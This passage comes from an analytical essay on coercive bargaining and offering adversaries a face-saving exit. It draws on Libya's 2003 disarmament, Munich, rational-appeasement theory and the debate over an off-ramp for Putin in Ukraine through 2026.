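| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China has military superiority, instead of the United States | Up 0.45 | Down 0.21 | Down 0.20 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam, instead of reopening it | No clear change | Up 0.35 | Down 0.25 |

As Cebul and colleagues expected, power made the threat more believable and the promise less so. Overall, it made respondents more willing to give in, because it strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the promise. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for the threat to become more believable. When a target already believes the threat, more power may do little except make it fear what comes next. This is a plausible explanation for American failures against much weaker states,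 but the experiment didn't test it.

A record of restraint did not weaken the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. But the comparison was with a China that had recently gone back on a deal, so part of the effect may be the damage done by cheating. The respondents were also ordinary citizens who had learned of China's record a few sentences earlier. A cabinet would have decades of behavior to consider, and its members would probably disagree about which parts were relevant.

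### Libya's bargain and what became of it

Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs in December 2003. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq that March. Pauly's chapter on the case, *They Will Laugh at Us*, argues that fear of an attack made Qaddafi more interested in a deal but also afraid to complete one.

For years the United States wanted Qaddafi gone, so no deal was possible. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands. United Nations sanctions would end if Libya surrendered two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while American sanctions would depend on Libya's weapons. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the United Nations suspended its sanctions. Libya could therefore see its opponents keep this smaller promise before it had to rely on them to lift American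 sanctions.

Secret talks about Libya's weapons of mass destruction began in March 2003. Qaddafi feared that a confession would give Washington an excuse to invade. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told his foreign minister. The Americans and British kept Israel out of the talks, along with Washington hardliners who might have wrecked them, such as John Bolton, a senior State Department official.

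In October, American and British intelligence agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Bolton, who didn't know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference. The White House kept it secret, and the negotiators showed the evidence privately to Libya's intelligence chief. Qaddafi's son Seif later said that this discretion had reassured his father that the two governments weren't looking for a pretext to attack. Libya agreed to inspections within two weeks, and admitted more as the negotiators showed how much they already knew.

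On 14 December, American television showed soldiers with the captured Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein. Qaddafi hesitated and asked for assurances that he wouldn't be next. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, spoke with him by telephone for half an hour, and Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

The timing supports Pauly, since Qaddafi became more hesitant when the threat to him was most vivid. But the evidence about his motives comes largely from Western officials and from his son Seif, who had an obvious reason to say that his father had trusted new friends rather than admit that his father had been scared.

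Over the next few years Libya regained diplomatic relations with the United States and won a seat on the Security Council. In a 2006 joint letter, Britain and Libya promised not to use force against each other's territory or political independence, but the United States never gave Libya a written security promise.

In March 2011, as Qaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in eastern Libya, the United States, Britain and other governments began bombing his forces to protect civilians. The campaign helped the rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him that October.

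The 2003 bargain hardly came up when American officials debated whether to intervene in Libya. Pauly compared memoirs by several participants and found only brief references to nuclear proliferation. President Barack Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might persuade countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion then moved on. The leaders believed a massacre was imminent, and a promise made by their predecessors didn't seem important. Nobody seems to have plotted to disarm Qaddafi and then attack him.

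Pauly considers the intervention a broken promise. Supporters of the intervention could reply that a deal about weapons didn't entitle Qaddafi to kill his own citizens, but other governments with nuclear programs had little reason to care about that distinction. When Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean state media replied that the United States had persuaded Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force".

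Iran apparently still trusted American promises enough to accept limits on its nuclear program in 2015, four years after Qaddafi's death, although the United States abandoned that agreement in 2018. Nobody can know whether Qaddafi would have survived if he had kept his own nuclear program. His officials thought in 2003 that they were a few years from a bomb, but Libyan scientists had struggled to make the equipment work.

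### Munich and the fear of rewarding threats

Critics of concessions usually cite the Munich agreement of September 1938. Hitler had threatened war over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, and Britain and France agreed to let him have it. He occupied Prague the following March and invaded Poland that September. Critics of an off-ramp for Russia in Ukraine likewise object that it would reward aggression.

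The argument is much older than Munich. Machiavelli warned that those who see a state yield "will not stop there, but will seek to extort further concessions". Economists later made a similar argument about a chain store with branches in many towns. A price war with the first local competitor may lose the chain money, but it can make other potential competitors think the chain enjoys fighting. If the chain gives in instead, they learn that it doesn't, and they all open shops.

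Munich is weaker evidence for this than people often assume, because Hitler's ambitions predated it. The New York Review of Books recounts a November 1937 conference at which Hitler told his generals that Germany had to absorb Austria and Czechoslovakia, perhaps as early as 1938, and fight for living space by 1943.

The Munich agreement may have done more harm by changing the military balance. Peden, in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, notes Churchill's claim that Britain, France and their potential allies could "easily" have stopped Hitler in 1938. Churchill thought the Czechs were far more formidable than the Poles, whom Hitler defeated a year later. Richard Langworth reports the historian Williamson Murray's finding that the balance shifted enormously in Germany's favor after Munich. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, see British policy as an attempt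 to buy time to rearm. But Germany was also arming, and it now had Czechoslovakia's border defenses.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found that German leaders in the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. If this is generally true, a concession that doesn't change that balance should do little harm to the credibility of a government's later threats, but one that shifts it toward the adversary, as ceding the Sudetenland did, could do a great deal.

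This may be compatible with the survey by Cebul and colleagues, in which China's record of restraint affected belief in its promises but had no clear effect on belief in its threats. Perhaps being seen to retreat harms a government less than being seen to cheat. The evidence is thin, since it combines one government's deliberations with a survey of Americans, but if this is right, it is encouraging for anyone who wants to offer a golden bridge.

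### When giving in is rational

In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) argues that the chain-store logic leaves out the limits on a state's resources. His model has a central power and two possible challengers, who don't know whether it is strong or weak. With unlimited resources, a weak power may fight the first challenger so that the second thinks it is strong. But if the fight uses up ships and money, the second challenger may attack because the power is exhausted. When even a strong power would give in to the first challenger to save its resources, giving in doesn't reveal weakness.

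Suppose Brenn has twelve warships and needs eight to deter an invasion by a larger neighbour. If it would lose six in a battle over fishing rights, it would compromise on those rights whether it was tough or timid.

Treisman's best historical example is Britain, which backed down in several disputes with the United States around 1900, including the Alaska boundary dispute. In 1895–96 it agreed to arbitration over Venezuela's border with British Guiana after President Grover Cleveland threatened to resist. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilized and France gave way, even though it might have concluded from the Venezuela dispute that Britain was weak.

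Spain did the opposite under Philip IV, whose ministers thought that losing face anywhere would bring down the whole empire. Its intervention in a succession dispute at Mantua, in Italy, diverted money from its war against the Dutch. Funding for its forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks.

Treisman says these cases illustrate his argument but don't test it. The argument also applies mainly to a state with several enemies. Machiavelli made the same exception, advising a ruler with more than one enemy to buy one of them off. The argument is less useful to a government whose only serious rival is the one demanding a concession, and Treisman agrees that yielding is never rational when a challenger means to destroy its opponent in a single round.

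He is also defending one-sided concessions, whereas a golden bridge gives the opponent something for withdrawing. The offer can therefore make retreat better than fighting but worse than never having started. Suppose Aldova's position was worth 40 before the landing. If it now accepts a retreat worth 15, it is 25 worse off than before it sent the soldiers, so the offer gives states little reason to attempt such landings.

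The exit still makes aggression somewhat less risky. Suppose a landing might win the island outright, which is worth 100. If failure means a fight worth 10, Aldova should land only if its chance of success is above one in three. If it can count on an exit worth 15 instead, that threshold falls to about 29 percent. The added temptation is small here, but it grows with the value of the exit and depends on Aldova expecting the exit in advance. A government may therefore do better to keep its terms private until its opponent is ready to leave.

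### Designing the exchange

Each side can limit its risk by exchanging concessions in stages. Aldova might withdraw 50 of its 200 soldiers while Brenn sends home a quarter of its ships. If Brenn then cheated, fighting would still be worth perhaps 8 to Aldova, so by the formula its president would need only about 29 percent confidence to take the first step. Brenn, in turn, makes concessions only for soldiers who have already left. The last stage is harder because Aldova gives up its remaining leverage, so the most valuable assurances should take effect before the final boats sail.

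If the two governments can't agree on a schedule, one of them can take a small conciliatory step and invite the other to match it. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this kind of strategy in 1962 and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* cites it in discussing how rivals reassure each other. Brenn could let one food ship through and wait for Aldova to respond. Brenn would lose little if Aldova did nothing, though an impatient public might object to a second attempt.

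The offer is also more believable if the threat becomes useless once the target complies. Brenn's cordon can starve the soldiers only while they are on the island. Sanctions are harder to make reassuring because they are already in force during the talks and somebody has to act to lift them. Pauly suggests giving them expiry dates, so that a legislature would have to vote to continue them rather than to end them.

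Outside guarantors can hold something that neither side trusts the other to hold. Neutral observers could occupy the island, or a third country could keep frozen money and release it as each stage is completed. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun recommends involving other great powers when the United States makes demands of a weak state, and giving that state's leader ways to save face. A guarantor is useful only if it will act when somebody cheats. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from several governments, including Russia, which later invaded it.

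The concession should help the opposing leader explain a retreat without helping the opposing army fight again. Aldova's fishing commission does this, and so did withdrawing the Jupiter missiles, which Kennedy already considered nearly useless. Ceding the Sudetenland did not, because it gave Hitler a triumph to show the German public and deprived the Czechs of the fortifications that might have slowed his army.

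## The dispute over an off-ramp for Russia in Ukraine

Seven weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Responsible Statecraft's *Ukrainian neutrality* (2022) argued that Moscow had left the United States and NATO a golden bridge, which was to agree to make Ukraine neutral, roughly on the lines of the 1955 treaty on Austria. After Vladimir Putin invaded on 24 February, advocates of a golden bridge wanted one for him instead.

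The Christian Science Monitor's *Wanted* (2022) reported that by 8 March Russian troops had stalled outside Kyiv and diplomats were looking for an exit ramp for Putin, although Washington and its European allies doubted that one was possible yet.

The argument that followed centered on five claims: that Putin was cornered, that he wanted a way out, that outsiders could supply it, that denying him one made nuclear war more likely, and that he could have one without profiting from the invasion. The case for an off-ramp holds only if most of these are true together. For instance, if Putin thought he was winning, an offer generous enough to tempt him would also have rewarded conquest.

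### A desperate gambler or a patient one

McTague (2022), in *Putin Needs an Off-Ramp*, compared Putin to a gambler who keeps raising the stakes because he will go bankrupt unless he turns the game around. McTague thought that Putin might lose his power, his wealth and even his life if he were defeated, and that he might use nuclear or biological weapons to avoid defeat. Shlomo Ben-Ami, a former Israeli diplomat quoted in The Week's *The debate over Putin's 'off-ramps,' explained*, said more generally that autocrats who lose wars also lose power "and, sometimes, their heads".

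In *Defeating Putin Is the Only Route to Peace in Ukraine*, Applebaum (2022) answered in May that Putin probably didn't feel cornered. His army had regrouped in the east and south. Oil and gas revenue was keeping Russia's recession much milder than Ukraine's, and Russian commanders seemed not to care how many of their soldiers died. He could reasonably expect to wear down Ukraine's troops, its economy and its foreign supporters, and then return to Kyiv.

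McTague and Applebaum could both accept the logic of gambling for resurrection, because their disagreement was about how Putin rated his chances of winning. A ruler who thinks he has one chance in ten might retreat in exchange for a token concession, but one who thinks his chances are even will refuse anything worth less than half a victory, and nobody in Kyiv was going to offer that much.

Putin most resembled McTague's gambler in September 2022. Ukraine broke through the Russian lines in the Kharkiv region and recaptured in days territory that Russia had taken months to occupy. On 21 September Putin ordered the mobilization of 300,000 reservists and said of his nuclear threats that he wasn't bluffing. On 30 September he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, although his army fully controlled none of them. Glasser, one of the sharpest critics of offering him an exit, described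 this in *Vladimir Putin Doesn't Want Your Off-Ramp* as what Putin "backed into a corner looks like".

The mobilization wasn't much of a gamble, though. It was unpopular and drove hundreds of thousands of people abroad, but it improved Putin's chances by giving the army the men it needed to hold its lines. The annexations are harder to explain this way, because they gained him no ground. They made retreat more embarrassing for him, much as the speech at the rally did for Aldova's president. Cambridge Blog's *Where is the Path to Peace in Ukraine?* notes that under Russian law all four regions now belong to Russia, including the parts Ukraine holds. Putin may have been trying to convince Ukraine and its supporters that he could no longer back down.

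Putin's personal danger also changed in March 2023, when the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Krcmaric's findings on rulers after Pinochet's arrest suggest that such a threat could make a leader hold on to power longer. *How to end Russia's war on Ukraine* (Ash, Bohr and colleagues, 2023), a report from the London institute Chatham House, rejects this kind of reasoning, listing the idea that Ukraine's pursuit of justice hinders peace among nine fallacies about the war. The warrant probably mattered little while Putin was secure in Moscow, since no Russian court would enforce it. It would matter a great deal if he lost power, when a promise of safety would be hardest to keep.

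### Leaving battles without leaving the war

Glasser argues against an off-ramp on the basis of Putin's record. Putin rose to power in 1999 by promoting a war in Chechnya and later sent troops to Georgia, Syria and Ukraine. Each time, Western officials speculated about which exit would tempt him, and each time he "just kept barreling down the highway". Glasser concludes that Putin has only ever used an off-ramp to get a temporary ceasefire that gave him some advantage.

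This is good evidence about Putin's habits, but in most of those wars he was winning or at least not losing, so the model would predict that he would stay. The record is also less uniform than Glasser suggests. In 2008 Russia halted its forces short of Georgia's capital and accepted a ceasefire negotiated by the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy. Its forces withdrew from most of the country but kept two breakaway regions. In December 2024, two years after Glasser wrote, rebels overthrew Russia's client in Syria, Bashar al-Assad. Putin gave Assad asylum and opened talks with the new rulers about keeping Russia's bases.

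Putin has retreated several times inside Ukraine. On 29 March 2022, Russia's deputy defense minister announced that the army would sharply reduce its operations around Kyiv to build trust for peace talks. But the army had failed to take the city, and within about a week it had left northern Ukraine. In June, Russia abandoned Snake Island, a Black Sea outpost, and called the withdrawal a gesture of goodwill.

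Putin also took a small but real off-ramp that autumn. Turkey and the United Nations had arranged for Ukraine to export grain by sea, with Russian participation in the inspections. On 29 October Russia suspended its part in the deal after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol. The grain ships sailed anyway, so Russia had to attack them, watch them or climb down. On 2 November it rejoined, explaining that Ukraine had given written guarantees not to use the shipping corridor for military purposes. Ukraine said it had promised nothing new. (Russia quit the deal for good the following July.)

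Putin retreated more quickly at home. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column toward Moscow. Putin called this treason on television and promised punishment. By that evening he had accepted a deal, brokered by the president of Belarus, that let Prigozhin go into exile without facing charges. Two months later Prigozhin died when his plane crashed. The Kremlin denied responsibility, but few people who followed the case would now rely on a similar promise.

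Putin will evidently retreat when the losses from holding a position grow too large. He has done so without concessions from Ukraine, and each retreat there left him free to continue the war elsewhere. An off-ramp from the whole war would require him to give up an aim as well as a position, and people who studied his aims disagreed about what he would settle for.

*A More Perfect Peace* distinguishes what Russia said it wanted in February 2022 from what it probably wanted. Its stated aims included a disarmed and neutral Ukraine, recognition of Russia's hold on Crimea, and independence for Donetsk and Luhansk. Its real aims probably included a pro-Russian government in Kyiv. Neutrality might satisfy Putin if he meant what he said, but it would be a poor substitute if he wanted to run the country.

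The economist Jeffrey Sachs (2022) proposed in March that Russia withdraw in exchange for Ukrainian neutrality. He more or less took Putin at his word, citing a telephone call in which Putin told the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that the war was mainly about demilitarization and neutrality. But Applebaum points out that Putin had also personally promised Macron there would be no war. Katherine Lawlor and Mason Clark of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought annexation was probably the only exit that interested Putin, according to The Week.

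### What the Istanbul talks offered

The best evidence on whether Putin would have settled comes from the talks of spring 2022. Russian and Ukrainian delegations began meeting in Belarus four days after the invasion, continued by video, and agreed on the outline of a treaty in Istanbul on 29 March, the day Russia announced its pullback from Kyiv.

Ukraine would become permanently neutral, allow no foreign bases and give up its plan to join NATO. In return, a group of guarantor states, including Russia, the United States, Britain, China and France, would promise to help defend it against any attack. Russia would accept Ukraine's bid to join the European Union. The two countries would discuss Crimea over the following 10 to 15 years, and their presidents would deal with the Donbas, the eastern area made up of Donetsk and Luhansk.

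Samuel Charap, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, thought at the time that something like this could end the war. As The Week summarizes his proposal, the assault would end, and Ukraine would get strong guarantees and a route into the European Union. Russia would no longer face the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO but would have to accept that Ukraine had left its sphere of influence for good. Two years later, Charap and the historian Sergey Radchenko obtained drafts of the treaty and interviewed several participants. Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from their account in *Foreign Affairs*.

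In the mid-April drafts, Russia wanted to limit Ukraine's peacetime army to 85,000 troops and 342 tanks, while Ukraine proposed 250,000 troops and 800 tanks. Russia also wanted to cut the range of Ukraine's missiles to 40 kilometers, while Ukraine proposed 280.

The more serious disagreement was over the guarantee. Ukraine's version obliged the guarantors to help after an attack. Russia inserted a clause under which they would act only if all of them agreed. Since Russia was one of the guarantors, it could have vetoed any response to a new Russian invasion. The two sides had meant the guarantee to solve a commitment problem, but this clause would have recreated it. With the clause and an army of 85,000, Ukraine would have been much easier to conquer after the treaty than before it.

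The talks faded in late April and May, and the participants disagree about who was to blame. Putin says Ukraine had practically agreed until the West told it to fight on. His supporters cite Davyd Arakhamia, who led Ukraine's delegation. Arakhamia said in a November 2023 interview that neutrality had been Russia's main demand, and that Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, had come to Kyiv in April and urged the Ukrainians to sign nothing. Johnson has denied wrecking a deal. In the same interview, Arakhamia gave other reasons for refusing, including that Ukraine would have had to change its constitution and that nobody trusted Russia to keep its word.

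Another explanation for the end of the talks is the massacre at Bucha. At the start of April, Ukrainian troops entering the towns Russia had left near Kyiv found the bodies of hundreds of civilians, many shot at close range. The killings made any deal harder for Zelensky to defend. But Charap and Radchenko point out that the delegations kept exchanging drafts for about two weeks afterwards, so Bucha didn't end the talks by itself.

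Charap and Radchenko think the talks failed for several reasons. Ukraine had won the battle for Kyiv and was growing more confident. Western governments didn't want to promise to fight Russia, and the negotiators hadn't consulted Washington about the guarantee before announcing it. Both delegations were also designing a long-term security order before they had arranged a ceasefire.

Their account supports part of the case for an off-ramp. Just after his worst defeat, Putin let his negotiators discuss a treaty that would have left Zelensky in office and Ukraine on its way into the European Union. This doesn't show he would have signed, because the clauses that would have decided whether Ukraine could defend itself were still in dispute. Most writers on the off-ramp had asked what Putin needed in order to stop, but in Istanbul it was Ukraine that couldn't get a believable assurance.

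### Whose bridge it was to build

In June 2022 Macron told French newspapers that the world must not humiliate Russia, so that diplomats could build an exit ramp when the fighting stopped. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, replied that such calls "can only humiliate France". Ukrainians took Macron's remark as an offer to spare the feelings of the government that was shelling them.

The political scientist Dominic Tierney made a fuller version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs*, drawing on the Soviet exit from Afghanistan. Ukrainian Post's *The West is afraid to humiliate Russia* summarizes his view that the West should give Putin a bridge that was at least "gilded" if it couldn't be golden. Tierney feared that a humiliated Russian public would develop a "Versailles syndrome", like Germany's resentment of the 1919 peace, and become aggressive again. The Ukrainian reply was that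 Western leaders should remember Munich instead, and that the argument was badly timed because Ukrainian troops were under heavy pressure in Luhansk that month.

McTague had been more careful about who should offer what. He wanted the negotiation to stay between Ukraine and Russia, so that great powers didn't strike a bargain without Ukraine, and he asked Western governments only not to block compromises Ukrainians were willing to make. Most of his examples of a fig leaf would have required little of Ukraine. Zelensky could promise never to seek nuclear weapons, for instance, which would let Putin claim to have removed a danger that existed only in Russian propaganda.

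Western governments could offer Russia some of what it wanted, including sanctions relief, the release of frozen reserves and limits on arms supplies to Ukraine. They could also decide whether to guarantee a settlement. But only Ukraine could agree to neutrality or cede territory such as Donetsk. This differed from 1962, when Kennedy could promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey because the United States partly controlled them.

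Applebaum doubted that any Ukrainian government could trade land for peace and stay in office. She also expected Ukrainians under occupation to resist, and cited guerrillas in the southern city of Melitopol who claimed to have killed several Russian officers. On this view, a deal over territory would move the violence behind Russian lines without ending it. In October 2022, after Russia's annexations, Zelensky signed a decree declaring talks with Putin impossible.

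Ukrainians have since become less opposed to giving up territory. In May 2022 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 82 percent opposed giving up any territory under any circumstances, and by December 2024 the figure was 51 percent. These polls leave out most people in occupied areas and many refugees, but the drop is large. It weakens Applebaum's claim that no Ukrainian government could ever make such a deal, though not the claim that the decision belongs to Ukraine.

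Foreigners who discuss concessions on Ukraine's behalf can also affect the fighting. According to *Why Ukraine Shouldn't Negotiate with Putin*, Western calls for Kyiv to compromise reinforce Putin's belief that his gamble will soon succeed. In the model's terms, advocates who want to make retreat more attractive may also raise the Kremlin's estimate of its chance of winning, and the second effect can be larger. Ash and colleagues describe a similar problem with arms supplies. Some commentators said that Ukraine couldn't win and so shouldn't get the weapons it would need to win, which made their forecast more likely to come true.

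A private offer would avoid most of this damage. The American officials who worried most about Putin's way out had private channels to Moscow, and in the autumn of 2022 they used them to discuss nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear alarm and the road out of Kherson

Many people who wanted an off-ramp worried more about Putin using nuclear weapons than about his dignity. Dartmouth's Dickey Center had warned that he might turn to them if his only choices were victory or death. In a June debate on WBUR (2022), Steven Simon, a fellow at MIT, asked what American interest could justify the risk of nuclear escalation and answered that "there really isn't one".

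Applebaum admitted she had shared this fear at the start of the war. She changed her mind because Russia had retreated from Kyiv and Kharkiv, which suggested that Putin and his generals could weigh the consequences of their actions. She argued that using a small nuclear weapon would achieve nothing on the battlefield and would ruin Russia's relations with India and China.

On 6 October 2022, Joe Biden told donors that the world hadn't faced such a prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis, and asked, "What is Putin's off-ramp?" The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that in late September American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent, partly because Ukraine might surround about 30,000 Russian troops near Kherson, a city on the west bank of the Dnipro River. William Burns, then the director of the CIA, has also said he thought the risk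 that autumn was real.

Washington responded mainly with threats and private contact, and nobody offered Putin any part of Ukraine. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, promised a "catastrophic" response to any nuclear attack. Glasser reports that the options included entering the war on Ukraine's side. Burns repeated the warning to his Russian counterpart in Ankara in November. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats.

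On 9 November, Russia's defense minister and its commander in Ukraine agreed on television to give up Kherson. Putin, who had announced less than six weeks earlier that the region's people were Russian citizens forever, did not appear. By 11 November, Russian troops had crossed to the east bank of the Dnipro, and Ukrainians were celebrating in the city's main square.

Russia's retreat from Kherson is fair evidence for Applebaum's side. Putin lost the only regional capital he had captured since invading in February 2022, on land he had just declared Russian, and he didn't use a nuclear weapon. He didn't use one in August 2024 either, when Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's own Kursk region.

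But Kherson also illustrates the old advice to leave a besieged army a way out. American intelligence had worried about a trapped army, but the Russians at Kherson could cross the river behind them by ferry and defend the far bank. Whether Ukraine left the crossing open on purpose or couldn't close it, the Russian command could choose a retreat that saved most of its men.

The absence of nuclear use does not show how large the risk was. That outcome was as likely as not if the chance of use was 50 percent, and very likely if it was 5 percent, so it only somewhat favors the lower figure. The case for caution also holds at a low probability, because the harm would be so large. But Russia's defeat at Kherson does undermine the idea that Putin needed outside concessions before he could accept a loss of that size.

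General Mark Milley, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Russia's retreat from the city of Kherson in November 2022 had created an opening and argued for negotiations that winter. In hindsight, this was one of Ukraine's strongest moments, since its offensive the following summer failed to break through. But the Kremlin insisted that any peace plan recognize its annexation of Ukrainian territory, including Kherson. Zelensky's ten-point plan required Russia to leave all of Ukraine, so the two governments would have had almost nothing to negotiate even if both had been eager to talk.

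### Paying for an exit with Ukrainian land

Ash and colleagues argued in June 2023 that most proposals for a settlement would lock in Russia's gains and encourage it to attack again. They said a ceasefire would give the Russian army time to recover, and that most likely outcomes would leave Russia at least as well off as on the day before the invasion. They recommended sending Ukraine far more arms so that it could win outright.

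Their test, a comparison with the day before the invasion, is sensible, and by that standard Charap's outline offered Russia little. Russia would have gained a formal promise of neutrality from a country with no early prospect of joining NATO, but thousands of its soldiers would have died, and it would have faced heavy sanctions and a hostile neighbor on its way into the European Union.

On 14 June 2024, Putin said he would order a ceasefire as soon as Ukraine began withdrawing from all of the four regions he had annexed and formally gave up joining NATO. Ukraine would have had to hand over territory that Russia had never captured, including Zaporizhzhia, a city of about 700,000 people before the war. It would also have had to let Russian troops back into Kherson. Putin also wanted the West to lift its sanctions. Zelensky called these terms an ultimatum.

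| When | What Russia wanted on territory | What else it wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March–April 2022, Istanbul drafts | Crimea left for later talks, the Donbas for the two presidents | Neutrality, a small Ukrainian army and a veto over help for Ukraine |
| June 2024, Putin's speech | All of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson | Neutrality, a weaker Ukrainian army and an end to sanctions |
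| November 2026, Abu Dhabi talks | The rest of Donetsk | Guarantees for Russia and talks on Europe's security order |

Putin demanded the least when his army had just failed, and much more when it was advancing slowly and Western aid looked uncertain. Khrushchev's demands shifted in the same way over a few days during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. This pattern fits Applebaum's view that pressure mattered more than politeness. It also suggests that the chance of an exit on modest terms, if there was one, lasted only a few weeks.

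An easy exit for Russia might not have lasted. Applebaum expected any ceasefire to hold only until the Russian army had rested and rearmed, as happened after the Donbas truce that followed the fighting of 2014. Cambridge Blog compares the danger with the eighteenth-century partitions of Poland, in which its neighbors removed it from the map in three stages, and says a settlement should be judged by how well it would prevent the next attack. In *Putin Isn't Fighting for Land in Ukraine*, written nearly three years into the full-scale war, Applebaum allows that someone might threaten or bribe Putin into a pause, but she thinks a treaty would fail unless it put an obstacle in his way, such as foreign troops in Ukraine or major rearmament.

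This objection is stronger than the complaint that any concession rewards aggression, and a careful advocate of an off-ramp can accept most of it. But the off-ramp then has to leave Ukraine better able to defend itself, which Russia's negotiators in Istanbul had spent weeks trying to prevent.

The total victory that Ash and colleagues wanted also had a weakness as an alternative. Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed within months of their report. They had warned that this would happen if the West sent too little, and faster deliveries might have changed the result, but nobody can test that now. Critics of the off-ramp still had to explain what Ukraine should do if its supporters weren't willing to send enough for a victory. If their answer was to keep fighting, Ukrainians would suffer more from it than commentators in London or Washington.

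### Victory on television

The historian Timothy Snyder thought the discussion rested on a mistake about Russian politics, because Putin could save face without foreign help. The Week quotes him as saying that if Putin loses in reality, he will "declare victory on television", and Russians will believe him or pretend to.

Putin's earlier retreats are good evidence that he could stop the war and present the decision to Russians as sensible. State media described the retreats from Kyiv and Snake Island as acts of goodwill, and the loss of Kherson as a hard but sensible decision to save soldiers' lives. Some Russian military bloggers were furious, but there were no large protests. Russia Matters' *Putin Has Off-Ramps* summarizes a supporting argument by two scholars at George Washington University. They found that Putin's appeal at home depended more on providing stability and prosperity than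 on aggressiveness, and that he presented himself as a cool-headed pragmatist.

Ordinary Russians would probably let Putin end the war. In October 2023 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that about 70 percent would support him if he ended it that week, but only about a third would if he also returned the annexed territories. The gap suggests that he could win support for a ceasefire along the front line more easily than for a full withdrawal, though people in a police state may not answer such questions honestly.

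Applebaum, by contrast, noted that state television in 2022 was promising total victory and that almost nobody had prepared the public for anything less. By the time of her later essay, Putin also had to show that nearly three years of fighting had served some purpose. A government that controls the news can change its story quickly, but it may be reluctant to test the limits of that ability.

Television also reaches only some of the people Putin has to worry about. Prigozhin, the generals and the families of the dead all knew how the war was going. *Putin's 'War Trap' And The Potential Price Of Peace* (Raufoglu, 2026) reported that analysts thought peace itself might be dangerous for Putin in a country changed by years of war. A declaration of victory or a face-saving clause in a peace agreement can do little about that risk.

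If Snyder is right, the concessions that outsiders discussed most were the least useful ones. Putin wouldn't need Ukrainian territory to present the war as a success on television. He might want it for other reasons, such as military advantage or a belief that the land is Russian, but then the offer would give him what he had set out to take. Outsiders would do better to concentrate on things he can't fabricate on television, such as relief from sanctions or a believable promise about where foreign troops will be.

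### The negotiations of 2025 and 2026

The United States did not openly try to give Putin an exit from the war until Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025. On 12 February, his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said it was unrealistic for Ukraine to join NATO or recover its pre-2014 borders. Trump telephoned Putin the same day. In March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, but Putin attached conditions that amounted to a refusal.

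In August, Trump threatened severe consequences if Putin didn't agree to a ceasefire, met him in Alaska, and then dropped the demand. In October he imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies. In November, his envoys produced a 28-point plan under which Ukraine would leave the part of Donetsk it still held, stay out of NATO and cap its army at 600,000. Russia would get gradual relief from sanctions and a return to the G8 group of leading economies. Everyone involved in the war would get an amnesty, the sort of personal protection that Goemans's work supports. Ukraine and its European supporters rewrote much of the plan, and Putin wouldn't accept the result.

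Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, agreed with Trump that someone had to talk to Putin but objected to making concessions in advance. He concluded in *Opinion Pieces* in December 2025 that Putin had accepted the year's concessions and asked for more. Champion (2026) went further, arguing in February that the United States had prolonged the war by taking pressure off the Kremlin and would end up forcing Ukraine into larger concessions than it should have had to make.

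The episode isn't a clean test of an off-ramp because Trump improved Putin's terms for stopping while also giving him reasons to think he could win. Trump criticized Ukraine in public and at one point suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. In the model, these changes work against each other. Putin could also expect a better offer if he waited, so even a good one wasn't worth accepting immediately. A fairer test would combine a firm offer that had an expiry date with steady support for Ukraine, which nobody has tried.

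By the summer of 2026 Russia's position looked worse. Belton (2026), in *As Russia fails to achieve war aims in Ukraine*, reported in June that Russia's offensive had stalled, that money was short, and that Ukrainian drones had disrupted supplies so badly that Crimea was rationing fuel. In a leading Russian foreign policy journal, the academic Vasily Kashin called Putin's war aims unachievable. He wrote that wars between roughly equal opponents, like this one, very rarely end in the total destruction of either.

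Moscow responded by bombing Kyiv more heavily and threatening Europe. Tatiana Stanovaya of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center told Belton that escalation was largely "the only way to respond to a situation which you can't control". This resembles the behavior of the gambler McTague described four years earlier. Russian analysts and a European official told Belton that the Kremlin might instead be using the threat of escalation to bring Washington back to negotiations, in the hope that Trump would make Zelensky give up Donetsk. A Russian academic close to senior diplomats said Putin still seemed to believe his army could take the rest of the region within months.

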